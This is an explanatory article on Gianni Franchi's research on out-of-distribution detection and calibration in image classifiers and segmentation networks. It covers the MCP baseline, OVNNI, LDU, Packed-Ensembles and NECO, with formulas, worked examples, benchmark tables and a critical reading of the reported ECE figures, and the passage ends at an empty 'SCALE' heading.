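# Gianni Franchi's research on out-of-distribution detection in deep vision models

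## Unfamiliar inputs and calibrated confidence

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a neural network is unlike the data the network was trained on. In computer vision, an OOD input is usually an image of something that belongs to none of the network's classes. An in-distribution input comes from the same kind of data as the training set. OOD detection is needed because an ordinary image classifier assigns one of its known classes to any image, often with high confidence. Calibration is a related task that concerns how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier, for example, is right on about 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. Both tasks concern when a network should be unsure, but a network can do well at one and badly at the other.

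Gianni Franchi has worked at ENSTA Paris, a French engineering school, since 2020. He mostly studies uncertainty in vision networks, usually with doctoral students and other co-authors, and on his page he describes his aim as building models that "know when they don't know". He is now also a research director at AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency.

Franchi gave two examples of the problem in *The unreasonable certainty of neural networks*, an ENSTA Paris interview that preceded a machine learning conference in May 2023. In the first, a network that can tell cats, dogs and birds apart is shown a picture of a car. Franchi suggested that it would probably answer "dog", because dogs vary more in shape than the other animals, and would do so with 90% confidence (an illustrative figure). In the second, a network in an autonomous vehicle has learned to recognise road signs, cars and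 common obstacles, but encounters a wild boar at the bend of a country road. The boar matches neither "tree" nor "pedestrian", and the vehicle may drive on. Excellent accuracy on the known classes would not have helped either network.

### From logits to a detection score

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score, a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Franchi (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning*, a set of course slides, gives the standard formula. For K classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class k is

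$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the animal network computes logits of 0.5 for cat, 3.0 for dog and −0.5 for bird when the input is a car. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03. If every logit were 10 lower, all three classes would fit the image far worse, but the probabilities would stay the same because the factor $e^{-10}$ cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The 90% therefore reflects only the lead of "dog" over "cat" and "bird", not how well any of the three fits. And since the three probabilities must add up to 1, no probability is left for "none of these".

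In *One Versus all for deep Neural Network Incertitude (OVNNI) quantification*, Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that combines one-versus-all networks with an ordinary classifier. They doubted that adding a class for "something else" would work for OOD detection. The extra class has to learn from a particular collection of other objects and will probably not generalise to objects outside it.

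The probabilities are still useful because a network often gives lower confidence to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, even if both values are high. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest detector that uses this difference. It takes the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class, the maximum class probability (MCP), as a score for how familiar the input is. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, give the decision rule for any such score S(x) and threshold λ. The detector accepts the input as in-distribution if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. With λ at 0.95, the rule flags the car, whose MCP is 0.90. With λ at 0.85, the car passes as a dog. A higher threshold also rejects more real dogs, so choosing λ involves a trade-off.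 An engineer can choose λ without any OOD images, for example by setting it so that 95% of held-out known images pass.

MCP is crude, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a baseline that is not trivial to beat. It was clear from the start that the number misleads when read alone, which Hendrycks and Gimpel showed by reporting the average MCP on misclassified and on OOD inputs. *Igeood* (2022), which presents a rival detector, attributes this to the softmax, whose outputs tend to put most of the probability on a single class. MCP is informative mainly in how it ranks the inputs.

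### Noise and ignorance

A low MCP can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Franchi's slides give the example of a network that classifies cats, dogs and cows, where some of the pictures contain camera noise. More training pictures like these would not remove the uncertainty, though a better camera might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. The slides illustrate this with a network that was trained on dogs and receives a photo of a cat, which may be perfectly sharp.

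MCP does not separate the two. Suppose two networks each give a blurred animal a probability of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Their average prediction is also 0.5 for each class. Now suppose that, for a car, one network gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1. The average is the same, and so is the MCP, although the networks agree completely in the first case and contradict each other in the second. *Torch-Uncertainty Overview*, a set of tutorial slides by Franchi, Lafage and colleagues (2025), lists mutual information, which does distinguish the two cases. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, where entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes. Mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the blurred animal and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the car. Calculating it requires several networks,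 or several versions of one.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the examples suggest, according to the tutorial. If a practitioner adds a new feature to each input, such as the view from a second camera, some noise that looked irreducible becomes reducible. A shift between training and deployment data can count as aleatoric, epistemic or both.

There is no ground truth for a network's epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to limited knowledge) about a given image. The tutorial says that this uncertainty is hard to quantify, so researchers often evaluate OOD detection instead. It treats calibration as part of evaluating aleatoric uncertainty. OOD detection is a reasonable but partial substitute, because a network may also have high epistemic uncertainty about a rare breed of dog, even though dogs are a known class, and testing whether it can separate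 dogs from cars will not reveal this.

### Three measures of detection and one of calibration

The threshold has to be chosen, so researchers usually compare detectors over many thresholds. With in-distribution inputs as the positive class, the true positive rate at a given threshold is the share of in-distribution inputs that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that pass. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

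FPR95 is the false positive rate at the point on that curve where the true positive rate is 95%, so lower is better. With an FPR95 of 30%, a detector that accepts 95% of known images also accepts 30% of unknown ones. Some authors instead treat OOD as the positive class. FPR95 is then the share of known inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is generally a different number. AUROC is the same either way.

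AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. If OOD inputs are the positives, recall is the share of them that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on how common OOD inputs are in the test set, so AUPR does too. A random detector's AUPR equals the share of positives, so Hendrycks and Gimpel printed that base value next to their results.

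For calibration the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(B_i) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_i)\,\bigr|$$

Here $B_i$ is the set of predictions in bin i, m is the number of bins and N is the number of predictions. A value of zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins; the OVNNI paper used 15.

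### A calibrated network that detects nothing

Two invented networks show how far these measures can diverge. Each classifies ten known images and gets eight right. Network A gives a confidence of 0.8 to every image, known or OOD. Network B gives 0.99 to the ten known images and 0.95 to every OOD image.

| | Confidence, known images | Accuracy, known images | Confidence, OOD images | ECE, known images | AUROC | FPR95 |
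|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Network B | 0.99 | 80% | 0.95 | 0.19 | 100% | 0% |

Network A is perfectly calibrated but useless as a detector, because it gives every image, known or unknown, the same confidence. Network B is badly overconfident. It is right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.99, which gives an ECE of 0.19. Yet a confidence threshold of 0.97 perfectly separates its known images from its unknown ones.

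AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while ECE depends on their actual values. Lowering network B's confidences from 0.99 and 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.76 would keep its AUROC at 100% and reduce its ECE to 0. The two goals are therefore compatible, but achieving one does not ensure the other. ECE is ordinarily computed only on known images, so a network's behaviour on OOD images cannot change it.

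One can also include OOD images when computing the ECE and count every prediction on them as an error. With ten OOD images added, network A's accuracy drops to 8 in 20 against a confidence of 0.8, so its ECE becomes 0.40. Network B's becomes 0.57. The ECE now reflects OOD images, but it still ranks network A, the useless detector, first. Its value also depends on how many OOD images the experimenter adds, so an ECE figure is hard to interpret without knowing which images were included.

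Real networks show the same split in a milder form. In the experiments in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), adding a training term that rewards calibration improved calibration on in-distribution data but did not help OOD detection. A different term, which lowers confidence on OOD inputs, improved detection drastically. Higher accuracy does not guarantee better detection either. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network architecture, trained on the ImageNet photo collection with different recipes. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard recipe, about 76%, then declined slightly.

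In the OVNNI paper, Franchi and colleagues argued conversely that the detection measures don't measure whether confidence is high on right answers and low on wrong ones, so they also reported ECE. They considered good calibration more important than a good AUROC or AUPR. That seems fair for a system that encounters almost only known classes. It is harder to accept in the case of the boar, at least if calibration means calibration on known images, because the vehicle depends on the boar's score falling below the threshold.

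### Rare objects among many pixels

A driving system has to locate things in a scene, so it typically uses semantic segmentation, which classifies every pixel of the image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Each pixel gets its own logits and softmax, so everything said above about an image applies to each pixel. The network has to assign the boar's pixels to some known class, perhaps road or vegetation. Anomaly segmentation applies OOD detection to each pixel to mark unknown objects, and MCP serves as a baseline here too. MCP predictably produces false alarms at the edges between familiar classes, such as road and pavement, where a pixel can get a low MCP.

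False alarms weigh heavily here because unknown objects usually fill a small part of the picture. Take a million pixels, of which 1% belong to an unknown object. A detector flags 80% of the unknown pixels and, wrongly, 10% of the known ones. That makes 8,000 correct flags and 99,000 false ones, a precision of about 7%. With the same two rates and equal numbers of known and unknown pixels, precision would be 89%. In general, if π is the share of unknown pixels, r the share of them that the detector flags and f the share of known pixels that it flags by mistake,

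$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

AUROC does not depend on the share π, so a detector can have a high AUROC and a very low AUPR on the same images. In the OVNNI paper, the MCP baseline reached an AUROC of 86.0% but an AUPR of only 5.4% on BDD Anomaly, a set of street scenes in which motorcycles and trains are the unknown classes. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library with benchmarks, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap on another driving dataset, with AUROC between 80% and 84% and AUPR around 20%. The AUPR figures from the two datasets are not directly comparable because the share of unknown pixels may differ. Within one dataset, AUPR better reflects what a driver would notice, because a car that brakes at every flag will mostly brake unnecessarily if precision is 7%.

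## OVNNI: one-versus-all networks on images and street scenes, 2020 to 2023

Because softmax probabilities add up to 1, an ordinary classifier cannot give all its classes a low probability at once. OVNNI, which Franchi and colleagues published in June 2020, keeps the ordinary classifier and adds a one-versus-all (OVA) network for each class. They call the ordinary classifier an all-versus-all (AVA) network because it chooses among all classes together. Each OVA network is a binary classifier that learns to tell its class from all the others. The OVA networks work independently, so all of them can give the same image a low probability.

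### Two probabilities for every class

Each OVA network trains on the whole training set with only two labels, positive and negative. For the dog network, dogs are positive and everything else is negative. With ten equally common classes, a network that always predicted "not a dog" would be right 90% of the time, so Franchi and his co-authors weight the training loss. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right label. Each label's weight is 1 minus its share of the training images, or 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for the rest, so both groups carry the same total weight (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1). The AVA network trains on the original labels in the usual way.

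For an input x, the score of class j is a product:

$$p_j(x) = P(Y_j = 1 \mid x, \omega^j) \times P(Y = j \mid x, \omega)$$

The first factor comes from the OVA network for class j, with weights $\omega^j$, and the second from the AVA network, with weights $\omega$. OVNNI predicts the class with the largest product and uses that product as the confidence.

The classifier for cats, dogs and birds is again the example, with invented figures for a dog and for the car. The car's AVA probabilities were calculated earlier from its logits.

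| Input | Network | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | AVA | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| | OVA | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| | Product | 0.004 | **0.92** | 0.0002 |
| Car | AVA | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| | OVA | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| | Product | 0.004 | **0.18** | 0.0006 |

MCP is 0.95 for the dog and 0.90 for the car, which leaves little room for a threshold between them. OVNNI's confidence is 0.92 for the dog and 0.18 for the car.

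The example works only because the dog network gives the car 0.20, although it never trained on a car. Franchi and colleagues argue that an OVA network learns something about OOD classes from the known ones. The dog network uses cats and birds as examples of everything that is not a dog, so the method needs no OOD training data. But if the network has learned to rule out whiskers and feathers, it might still accept a car. Franchi and colleagues had a similar worry about adding a "something else" class to a classifier, and they acknowledge that OVNNI also uses known classes as background. They answer that OVNNI combines many overlapping decision boundaries with the AVA network. A car gets a high score only if the AVA network and the OVA network for the same class both give it a high probability.

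They list four requirements for a confidence measure: it should have fixed bounds, be low for OOD inputs, match the accuracy of the predictions, and rise as the training set grows. A product of two probabilities meets the first requirement because it always lies between 0 and 1. The experiments test the second and third, but none varies the amount of training data. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't by itself help confidence match accuracy. If both are 0.9 for a group of images and 90% of the predictions are right, their product of 0.81 is too low.

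### Digits, letters and small photographs

The main competing method was the Deep Ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017. It trains several copies of a network on the same task from different random starts and averages their predictions. The copies learn different solutions, which tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If three of five networks give the car 0.90 for dog and the other two give it 0.05, the average for dog is 0.56. OVNNI's networks differ because they learn from different labels.

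The easiest test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as the known data and the letters in NotMNIST as OOD data. OVNNI reached an AUROC of 99.3%, against 97.2% for Deep Ensembles and 94.0% for MCP. Its FPR95 was 3.5%, against 9.2% and 24.6%.

The second test used ResNet50, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The OOD images came from SVHN, a set of photographed digits. MCP had an AUROC of 80.4% and OVNNI 92.2%, but Deep Ensembles did slightly better at 93.0%. The methods ranked the same on FPR95, with 61.5% for MCP, 23.3% for OVNNI and 19.3% for Deep Ensembles. Deep Ensembles also classified the known images more accurately than OVNNI, at 95.0% against 93.3%.

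The OVNNI paper uses SVHN because that dataset's images certainly come from a different distribution than the training data. These inputs are very unfamiliar, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a network trained on dogs would detect a wolf as out-of-distribution.

### Three sets of street scenes

The other three experiments were in anomaly segmentation. One used CamVid, a small driving dataset that Franchi and his co-authors call easy. They trained ENet, a compact segmentation network, on all the CamVid classes except pedestrians, bicycles and cars. They marked the pixels of those three classes as unlabelled, so the objects stayed visible in the training images.

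StreetHazards is a synthetic dataset of scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. Its training scenes come from three virtual towns, and its test scenes contain inserted 3D models of objects that do not belong there (*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, 2019). Franchi and colleagues show examples with a chair, a rocket and a spider. The dataset has 5,125 training images and 1,500 test images. The OVNNI paper lists 250 OOD classes, but *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes them as 250 unique models, so there may be fewer distinct kinds of object.

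BDD-Anomaly consists of real photographs from the driving dataset BDD100K. Franchi and colleagues used a version with 6,688 training and 361 test images, 17 known classes and two unknown ones, motorcycles and trains. Another version also holds out bicycles and has 6,280 training and 810 test images, according to *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), so scores on "BDD-Anomaly" are not always comparable. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), which presents a competing benchmark, shows that annotators wrongly marked some known objects in the dataset as trains or bicycles, so a detector loses points for correctly accepting them.

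The experiments on StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly used PSPNet, a larger segmentation network built on ResNet50. Each cell below gives AUROC, AUPR and FPR95, in percent.

| Dataset | MCP | Deep Ensembles | OVA networks alone | OVNNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid | 75.4 / 10.0 / 65.1 | 79.7 / 13.0 / 55.3 | 97.1 / 71.1 / 13.5 | 96.1 / 61.2 / 16.5 |
| StreetHazards | 88.7 / 6.9 / 26.9 | 90.0 / 7.2 / 25.4 | 91.6 / 12.7 / 21.9 | 91.2 / 12.6 / 22.2 |
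| BDD-Anomaly | 86.0 / 5.4 / 27.7 | 87.0 / 6.0 / 25.0 | 87.0 / 4.9 / 29.0 | 87.2 / 6.7 / 25.0 |

The gain on CamVid is far larger than on the other two datasets, possibly because of the unlabelled pixels. The paper does not state whether the OVA networks skipped these pixels or learned from them as "not this class". If they learned from them, they trained on the same cars and pedestrians that later served as unknown objects. This is conjecture, but it would explain why the gain is smaller on datasets whose training images contain no such objects.

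The OVNNI paper reports an improvement of up to 42.8% on StreetHazards, where AUPR rises from 7.2% to 12.6% and the gain is calculated as a share of the new value. This is a real advance over Deep Ensembles, though most flags would still be false alarms at most thresholds. On BDD-Anomaly, OVNNI leads Deep Ensembles by 0.2 points of AUROC and ties on FPR95. The tables give no spread across repeated training runs, so it is hard to say that OVNNI does better on this dataset.

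### What the AVA network contributes

The OVA networks alone beat OVNNI at detection on CamVid, by a clear margin, and on StreetHazards, by a hair. So why multiply?

OVNNI multiplies each one-versus-all (OVA) network's probability by the all-versus-all (AVA) network's probability for the same class, mainly to improve accuracy. Each OVA network trains separately, and nothing makes its probabilities comparable with those of the others. Suppose that for a photo of a cat, the cat network gives 0.80 and the dog network 0.85. The OVA networks alone would answer "dog". If the AVA network gives cat 0.70 and dog 0.28, the products are 0.56 and 0.24, and OVNNI correctly answers "cat". On CIFAR-10, the OVA networks alone reached 89.3% accuracy and OVNNI 93.3%. (The paper's text describes AVA as less accurate than OVA, but in its results the AVA network reached 93.1%.) On CamVid, multiplying raised the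 mean intersection over union, a measure of how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, from 52.8% to 66.1%.

The effect on detection varies by dataset. On CIFAR-10 the AVA network had an AUROC of 80.4%, the OVA networks 88.5% and the product 92.2%, so the two kinds of network evidently made different mistakes. On CamVid the AVA network had an AUROC of only 75.4%, against 97.1% for the OVA networks, and multiplying by its probabilities lowered AUROC by a point and AUPR by ten. This is probably because an AVA network gives low probabilities at the edges between known classes, which brings the scores of familiar pixels closer to those of unknown ones. A team that needs only an anomaly map might do better with the OVA networks alone, at least on scenes like CamVid's. On BDD-Anomaly, however, the product had better AUPR and FPR95 than the OVA networks.

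### What the ECE figures measure

Deep Ensembles had better detection scores than OVNNI on CIFAR-10, but Franchi and colleagues treated calibration as more important than AUROC in discussing these results. They reported an ECE of 0.187 for OVNNI, 0.422 for Deep Ensembles and 0.606 for MCP, and concluded that OVNNI was better calibrated.

The baseline's ECE of 0.606 is too high to describe calibration on CIFAR-10 images. The baseline's accuracy was 93.1%, so even if the network were 100% confident in every answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be only 0.069. The column heading is "ECE (%)", but the figures are probably not percentages, because 0.606% would mean nearly perfect calibration in a network that the paper presents as overconfident.

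The authors probably computed this ECE over CIFAR-10 and SVHN together and counted every prediction on an SVHN image as an error. They also counted OOD images as errors for another measure in the same table, which separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. The standard test sets have 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 SVHN images, so 9,310 correct answers out of 36,032 would give an accuracy of 25.8%. An ECE of 0.606 would then correspond to an average confidence of about 0.86, which is plausible for an overconfident network.

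If this inference is right, the ECE here mostly measures how confident a method is on SVHN images. Under the same assumptions, the average confidence on those images is roughly 0.83 for MCP, 0.58 for Deep Ensembles and 0.26 for OVNNI. OVNNI's low confidence helps with detection, because an engineer who sets a threshold of 0.5 without tuning would catch more of the unknown images. But it is not evidence that OVNNI is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence on known images.

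A later poster on OVNNI supports the same conclusion. Franchi and colleagues kept the old column and added one for CIFAR-10 headed "Real ECE", which they did not define. The values are 0.0278 for MCP, 0.0185 for OVNNI and 0.0124 for Deep Ensembles, all plausible for known images alone. If that is what they measure, Deep Ensembles were better than OVNNI at both detection and calibration on CIFAR-10, and the argument for preferring OVNNI there fails. The OVA networks alone had a Real ECE of 0.0803, so multiplying by the AVA probabilities improved calibration considerably.

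Counting OOD images as errors has less effect on street scenes because unknown objects fill few pixels. OVNNI's ECE was 0.025 on CamVid, against 0.112 for Deep Ensembles, and 0.081 against 0.170 on BDD-Anomaly. On StreetHazards the two were nearly equal, at 0.048 and 0.051. These figures support the calibration claim better than those for CIFAR-10 do. However, the baseline's ECE of 0.159 on BDD-Anomaly is above 0.101, the most that overconfidence could produce at 89.9% accuracy, and the unknown objects are probably too small to explain the difference. The calculation may also have included unlabelled pixels.

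### One network per class, and cheaper ways

OVNNI needs one network per class plus one more, which makes 11 networks for CIFAR-10, 14 for the 13 known classes of StreetHazards and 1,001 for a dataset with 1,000 classes. A Deep Ensemble can have any number of networks. In the journal version, *One Versus All for Deep Neural Network for Uncertainty (OVNNI) Quantification* (2022), Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues acknowledged the extra computation but argued that the method's ease of use and its independence from any particular OOD dataset make up for it.

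One network can also do the work of all the OVA networks. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, published this idea a month after OVNNI. They replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, which turns the logit $z_k$ into a probability without regard to the other logits:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

The loss adds up the binary cross-entropies of all the classes, so a single network learns every one-versus-all task together with no extra computation. Unlike softmax probabilities, the resulting probabilities depend on the absolute level of the logits. A logit of 3.0 for "dog" gives a probability of 0.95. If every logit were 10 lower, that probability would fall to 0.0009, whereas the softmax would still give "dog" 0.90.

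For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN as OOD data, the change raised AUROC from 70.3% to 89.3%. Padhy and colleagues used a different architecture from OVNNI's, with a much weaker baseline, so this does not show whether one network matches OVNNI's eleven. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, AUROC on SVHN rose only from 64.2% to 67.0%. Padhy and colleagues also tried a variant that computes each logit from the distance between an image's feature vector (the numbers just before the final layer) and a learned centre for the class. This variant was the best calibrated of their methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but its AUROC on SVHN was only 61.9%, because it gave low confidence both to unknown images and to known images that it misclassified, and that overlap lowers AUROC.

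Franchi's later work reduced computation in other ways. *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presented LDU, which needs a single pass through a single network. LDU computes the cosine similarity between an image's feature vector and a set of learned reference vectors, called prototypes. One output uses these similarities to classify the image, and another uses them to estimate how large the network's error will be. Extra terms in the training loss push the prototypes apart and keep the features from depending on only one of them. These terms are meant to prevent feature collapse, in which the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones.

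For segmentation, LDU took 14 milliseconds per image, the same as the unmodified network, while a Deep Ensemble took 56. Its detection results on BDD-Anomaly were close to those of both methods that need more computation, with an AUROC of 87.1%, an AUPR of 5.8% and an FPR95 of 26.2%. LDU's weak point is its error estimate, which is trained on mistakes on known data and may therefore reflect noise in the data more than a lack of knowledge. Franchi and colleagues proposed a second round of training on artificial outliers to correct this, but tried it only on a two-dimensional toy problem. Their ECE figures for CIFAR-10 range from 0.38 to 0.57 at accuracies of 88% to 90%, which is again far too high to come from known images alone.

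In 2023, Olivier Laurent, Adrien Lafage and colleagues including Franchi published Packed-Ensembles, which average their members' predictions, as a Deep Ensemble does, but fit all the members into one network. They use grouped convolutions, which split a layer's channels into groups that do not exchange information, so each chain of groups acts as a separate small network and all of them run in the same pass. A convolution with C input and C output channels has a number of weights proportional to C². Splitting it into M groups reduces this to M × (C/M)² = C²/M. With four groups, the designer can therefore double the layer's width and keep the original number of weights.

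Segmentation research has moved away from the kind of network that OVNNI used. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) count detectors based on the prediction uncertainty of convolutional networks among the early approaches. Mask transformers, which predict whole regions instead of separate pixels, superseded them, and recent detectors build on large pretrained models. The usual benchmarks have changed too. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) lists LostAndFound, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan as the standard ones for driving. *LARAD* (2026) reports an average precision, a common estimate of AUPR, of 96.6% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. The gap between this score and OVNNI's 12.6% on StreetHazards does not measure progress, because the two benchmarks use different images with different shares of unknown pixels. OVNNI's scores are best compared with the baselines of 2020.

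## Detection from a trained network's features: NECO and the effect of model size, 2023 to 2025

OVNNI and the less computationally demanding methods that followed it need a special design or training. A post-hoc detector instead computes a score from numbers that a trained classifier already produces, so an engineer can add it to a model already in use without retraining the model or reducing its accuracy. MCP is one such score, but it is computed after the last layer, which discards much of what the network has computed. For example, a standard vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, computes a feature vector of 768 numbers. If it has ten classes, the last layer reduces that vector to ten logits, so two images can have very different features but identical logits.

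In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) proposed a detector that relies on a regularity in the features of heavily trained networks. Franchi is the paper's last author. Mouïn Ben Ammar worked at ENSTA Paris and at the research centre of the aerospace company Safran.

### Neural collapse and a right angle

Training usually continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described how the features change in this late phase and called it neural collapse. Images of the same class end up with nearly the same feature vector, the mean of their class. The class means, measured from the average of all features, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. With three classes, such as cats, dogs and birds, the means would point 120° apart in a plane. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between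 any two means is −1/(C − 1). The weights of the last layer also line up with the class means, so the network eventually assigns each image to the class whose mean is nearest.

All of this concerns known images. Ben Ammar and colleagues proposed a further property that concerns unknown ones. Take the average feature vector of a whole OOD dataset. As training goes on, they argued, this vector becomes orthogonal (at a right angle) to every class mean. They measured the deviation as an average absolute cosine:

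$$\mathrm{OrthoDev} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|\frac{\langle \mu_c, \mu^{\mathrm{OOD}}\rangle}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|\mu^{\mathrm{OOD}}\|}\right|$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of class c and $\mu^{\mathrm{OOD}}$ is that of the OOD data. Exact right angles between them give 0. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10 and computed the measure at regular intervals, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data. It fell towards zero for both networks, and further for the ViT. The training loss doesn't depend on OOD images, so it doesn't force this outcome. The number of dimensions may explain part of it, since two arbitrary directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are often close to a right angle.

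### The NECO score and its theory

Principal component analysis of the training features finds the directions along which they vary most. After collapse, these are the directions that separate the class means. NECO keeps the first d of them, projects a new image's feature vector h(x) onto them with a matrix P, and divides the length of the projection by the length of the whole vector:

$$\mathrm{NECO}(x) = \frac{\|P\,h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|}$$

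Suppose there are three features and the first two coordinates form the principal space. An image of a dog has the feature vector (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5 and its projection (3, 4) also has length 5, so the score is 1. An image of a car has the vector (0, 3, 4), which also has length 5, but its projection (0, 3) has length 3, so the score is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector would accept the dog and flag the car.

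The ratio does not depend on the vector's length, so (0.3, 0.4, 0) would also score 1. Ben Ammar and colleagues therefore multiply it by the network's largest logit, which restores information about how strongly the image matches a class. Unlike MCP, the largest logit falls when all the logits fall together. If the largest logit is 12 for the dog and 9 for the car, the final scores are 12 and 5.4. The paper's formula and pseudo-code omit this multiplication, but its main ImageNet results include it.

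Their theorem about the ratio makes three assumptions: the features of known images have collapsed onto their class means, the means are evenly spread, and the mean OOD vector is orthogonal to all of them. Under these assumptions, for some d much smaller than the number of features, the mean OOD vector scores 0 and known images score above 0. The proof relies on a lemma that projection keeps orthogonal vectors orthogonal, which is false in general. The mean OOD vector still scores 0, because under the theorem's assumptions the principal directions lie in the span of the class means, and a vector orthogonal to all the means has no component there.

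Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers the average OOD image, not each one. For example, two cars with the vectors (0, 3, 4) and (0, −3, 4) have the mean (0, 0, 4), which scores 0, but each car scores 0.6. The assumptions also cannot all hold for a ViT trained on ImageNet, because a thousand evenly spread class means need 999 dimensions and the ViT has 768. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that this shortage is why the largest logit helps so much.

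### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

On ImageNet, they compared NECO with about a dozen other post-hoc detectors and averaged the results over five OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent and shows the two factors of the score separately. SwinV2 and DeiT are other kinds of vision transformer.

| Network | MCP | Largest logit alone | Ratio alone | NECO (product) | Best other detector |
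|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 45.0 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 27.5 | 29.5 (ViM) |
| SwinV2 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 (MCP) |
| DeiT | 68.4 | 67.5 | 88.8 | 63.9 | 67.5 (largest logit) |
| ResNet-50 | 74.5 | 78.2 | 84.8 | 71.4 | 70.9 (KL-Matching) |

ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector outside the principal directions. KL-Matching compares an image's predicted class probabilities with those typical of each class.

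The product beats both of its factors on all four networks, so the geometry adds something to the logit. But the ratio alone is worse than MCP on DeiT and ResNet-50. Ben Ammar and colleagues suspect that DeiT's training, in which the network also learns from another network's outputs, hinders collapse. A lack of dimensions can't explain the ResNet-50 result, because that network has 2,048 features for 1,000 classes. NECO does less well by AUROC than by FPR95. It came first on the ViT with 94.1%, third on SwinV2 and ResNet-50, and fifth on DeiT by AUROC.

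With CIFAR-10 as the known data, NECO had little room to improve on MCP for the ViT. Average AUROC over the two OOD datasets, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, was 99.0% for MCP and 99.4% for NECO. For the ResNet-18, NECO raised AUROC from 88.6% to 91.3% and cut FPR95 from 57.1% to 39.1%. According to the paper's text, NECO beat the best rival on the ResNet-18 by 1.28 points of AUROC, but that is its lead over ViM. NuSA, an older detector in the same table that also compares part of the feature vector with the whole, is only 0.56 points behind NECO.

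NECO did badly in one case, where a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 had to detect CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC was 70.3%, against 75.4% for MCP. Ben Ammar and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-100 including all the CIFAR-10 classes, but it has no cats, dogs or horses. It does have close relatives such as wolves and pickup trucks, and the features of a dog may well point in much the same direction as those of a wolf. Such similarity is a problem for any detector that relies on unknown images lying at a right angle to known ones.

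The published figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of directions d separately for each OOD test set, taking the value that gave the lowest FPR95 on that set. A deployed system has no such test set to tune on. For the ViT on ImageNet, d ranged from 140 to 490. The researchers report that the results change little once d is large enough, and suggest keeping enough directions to explain 90% of the variance in the training features. The main tables don't use that rule, and a two-point lead over ViM is small enough for the tuning to matter.

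### SCALE

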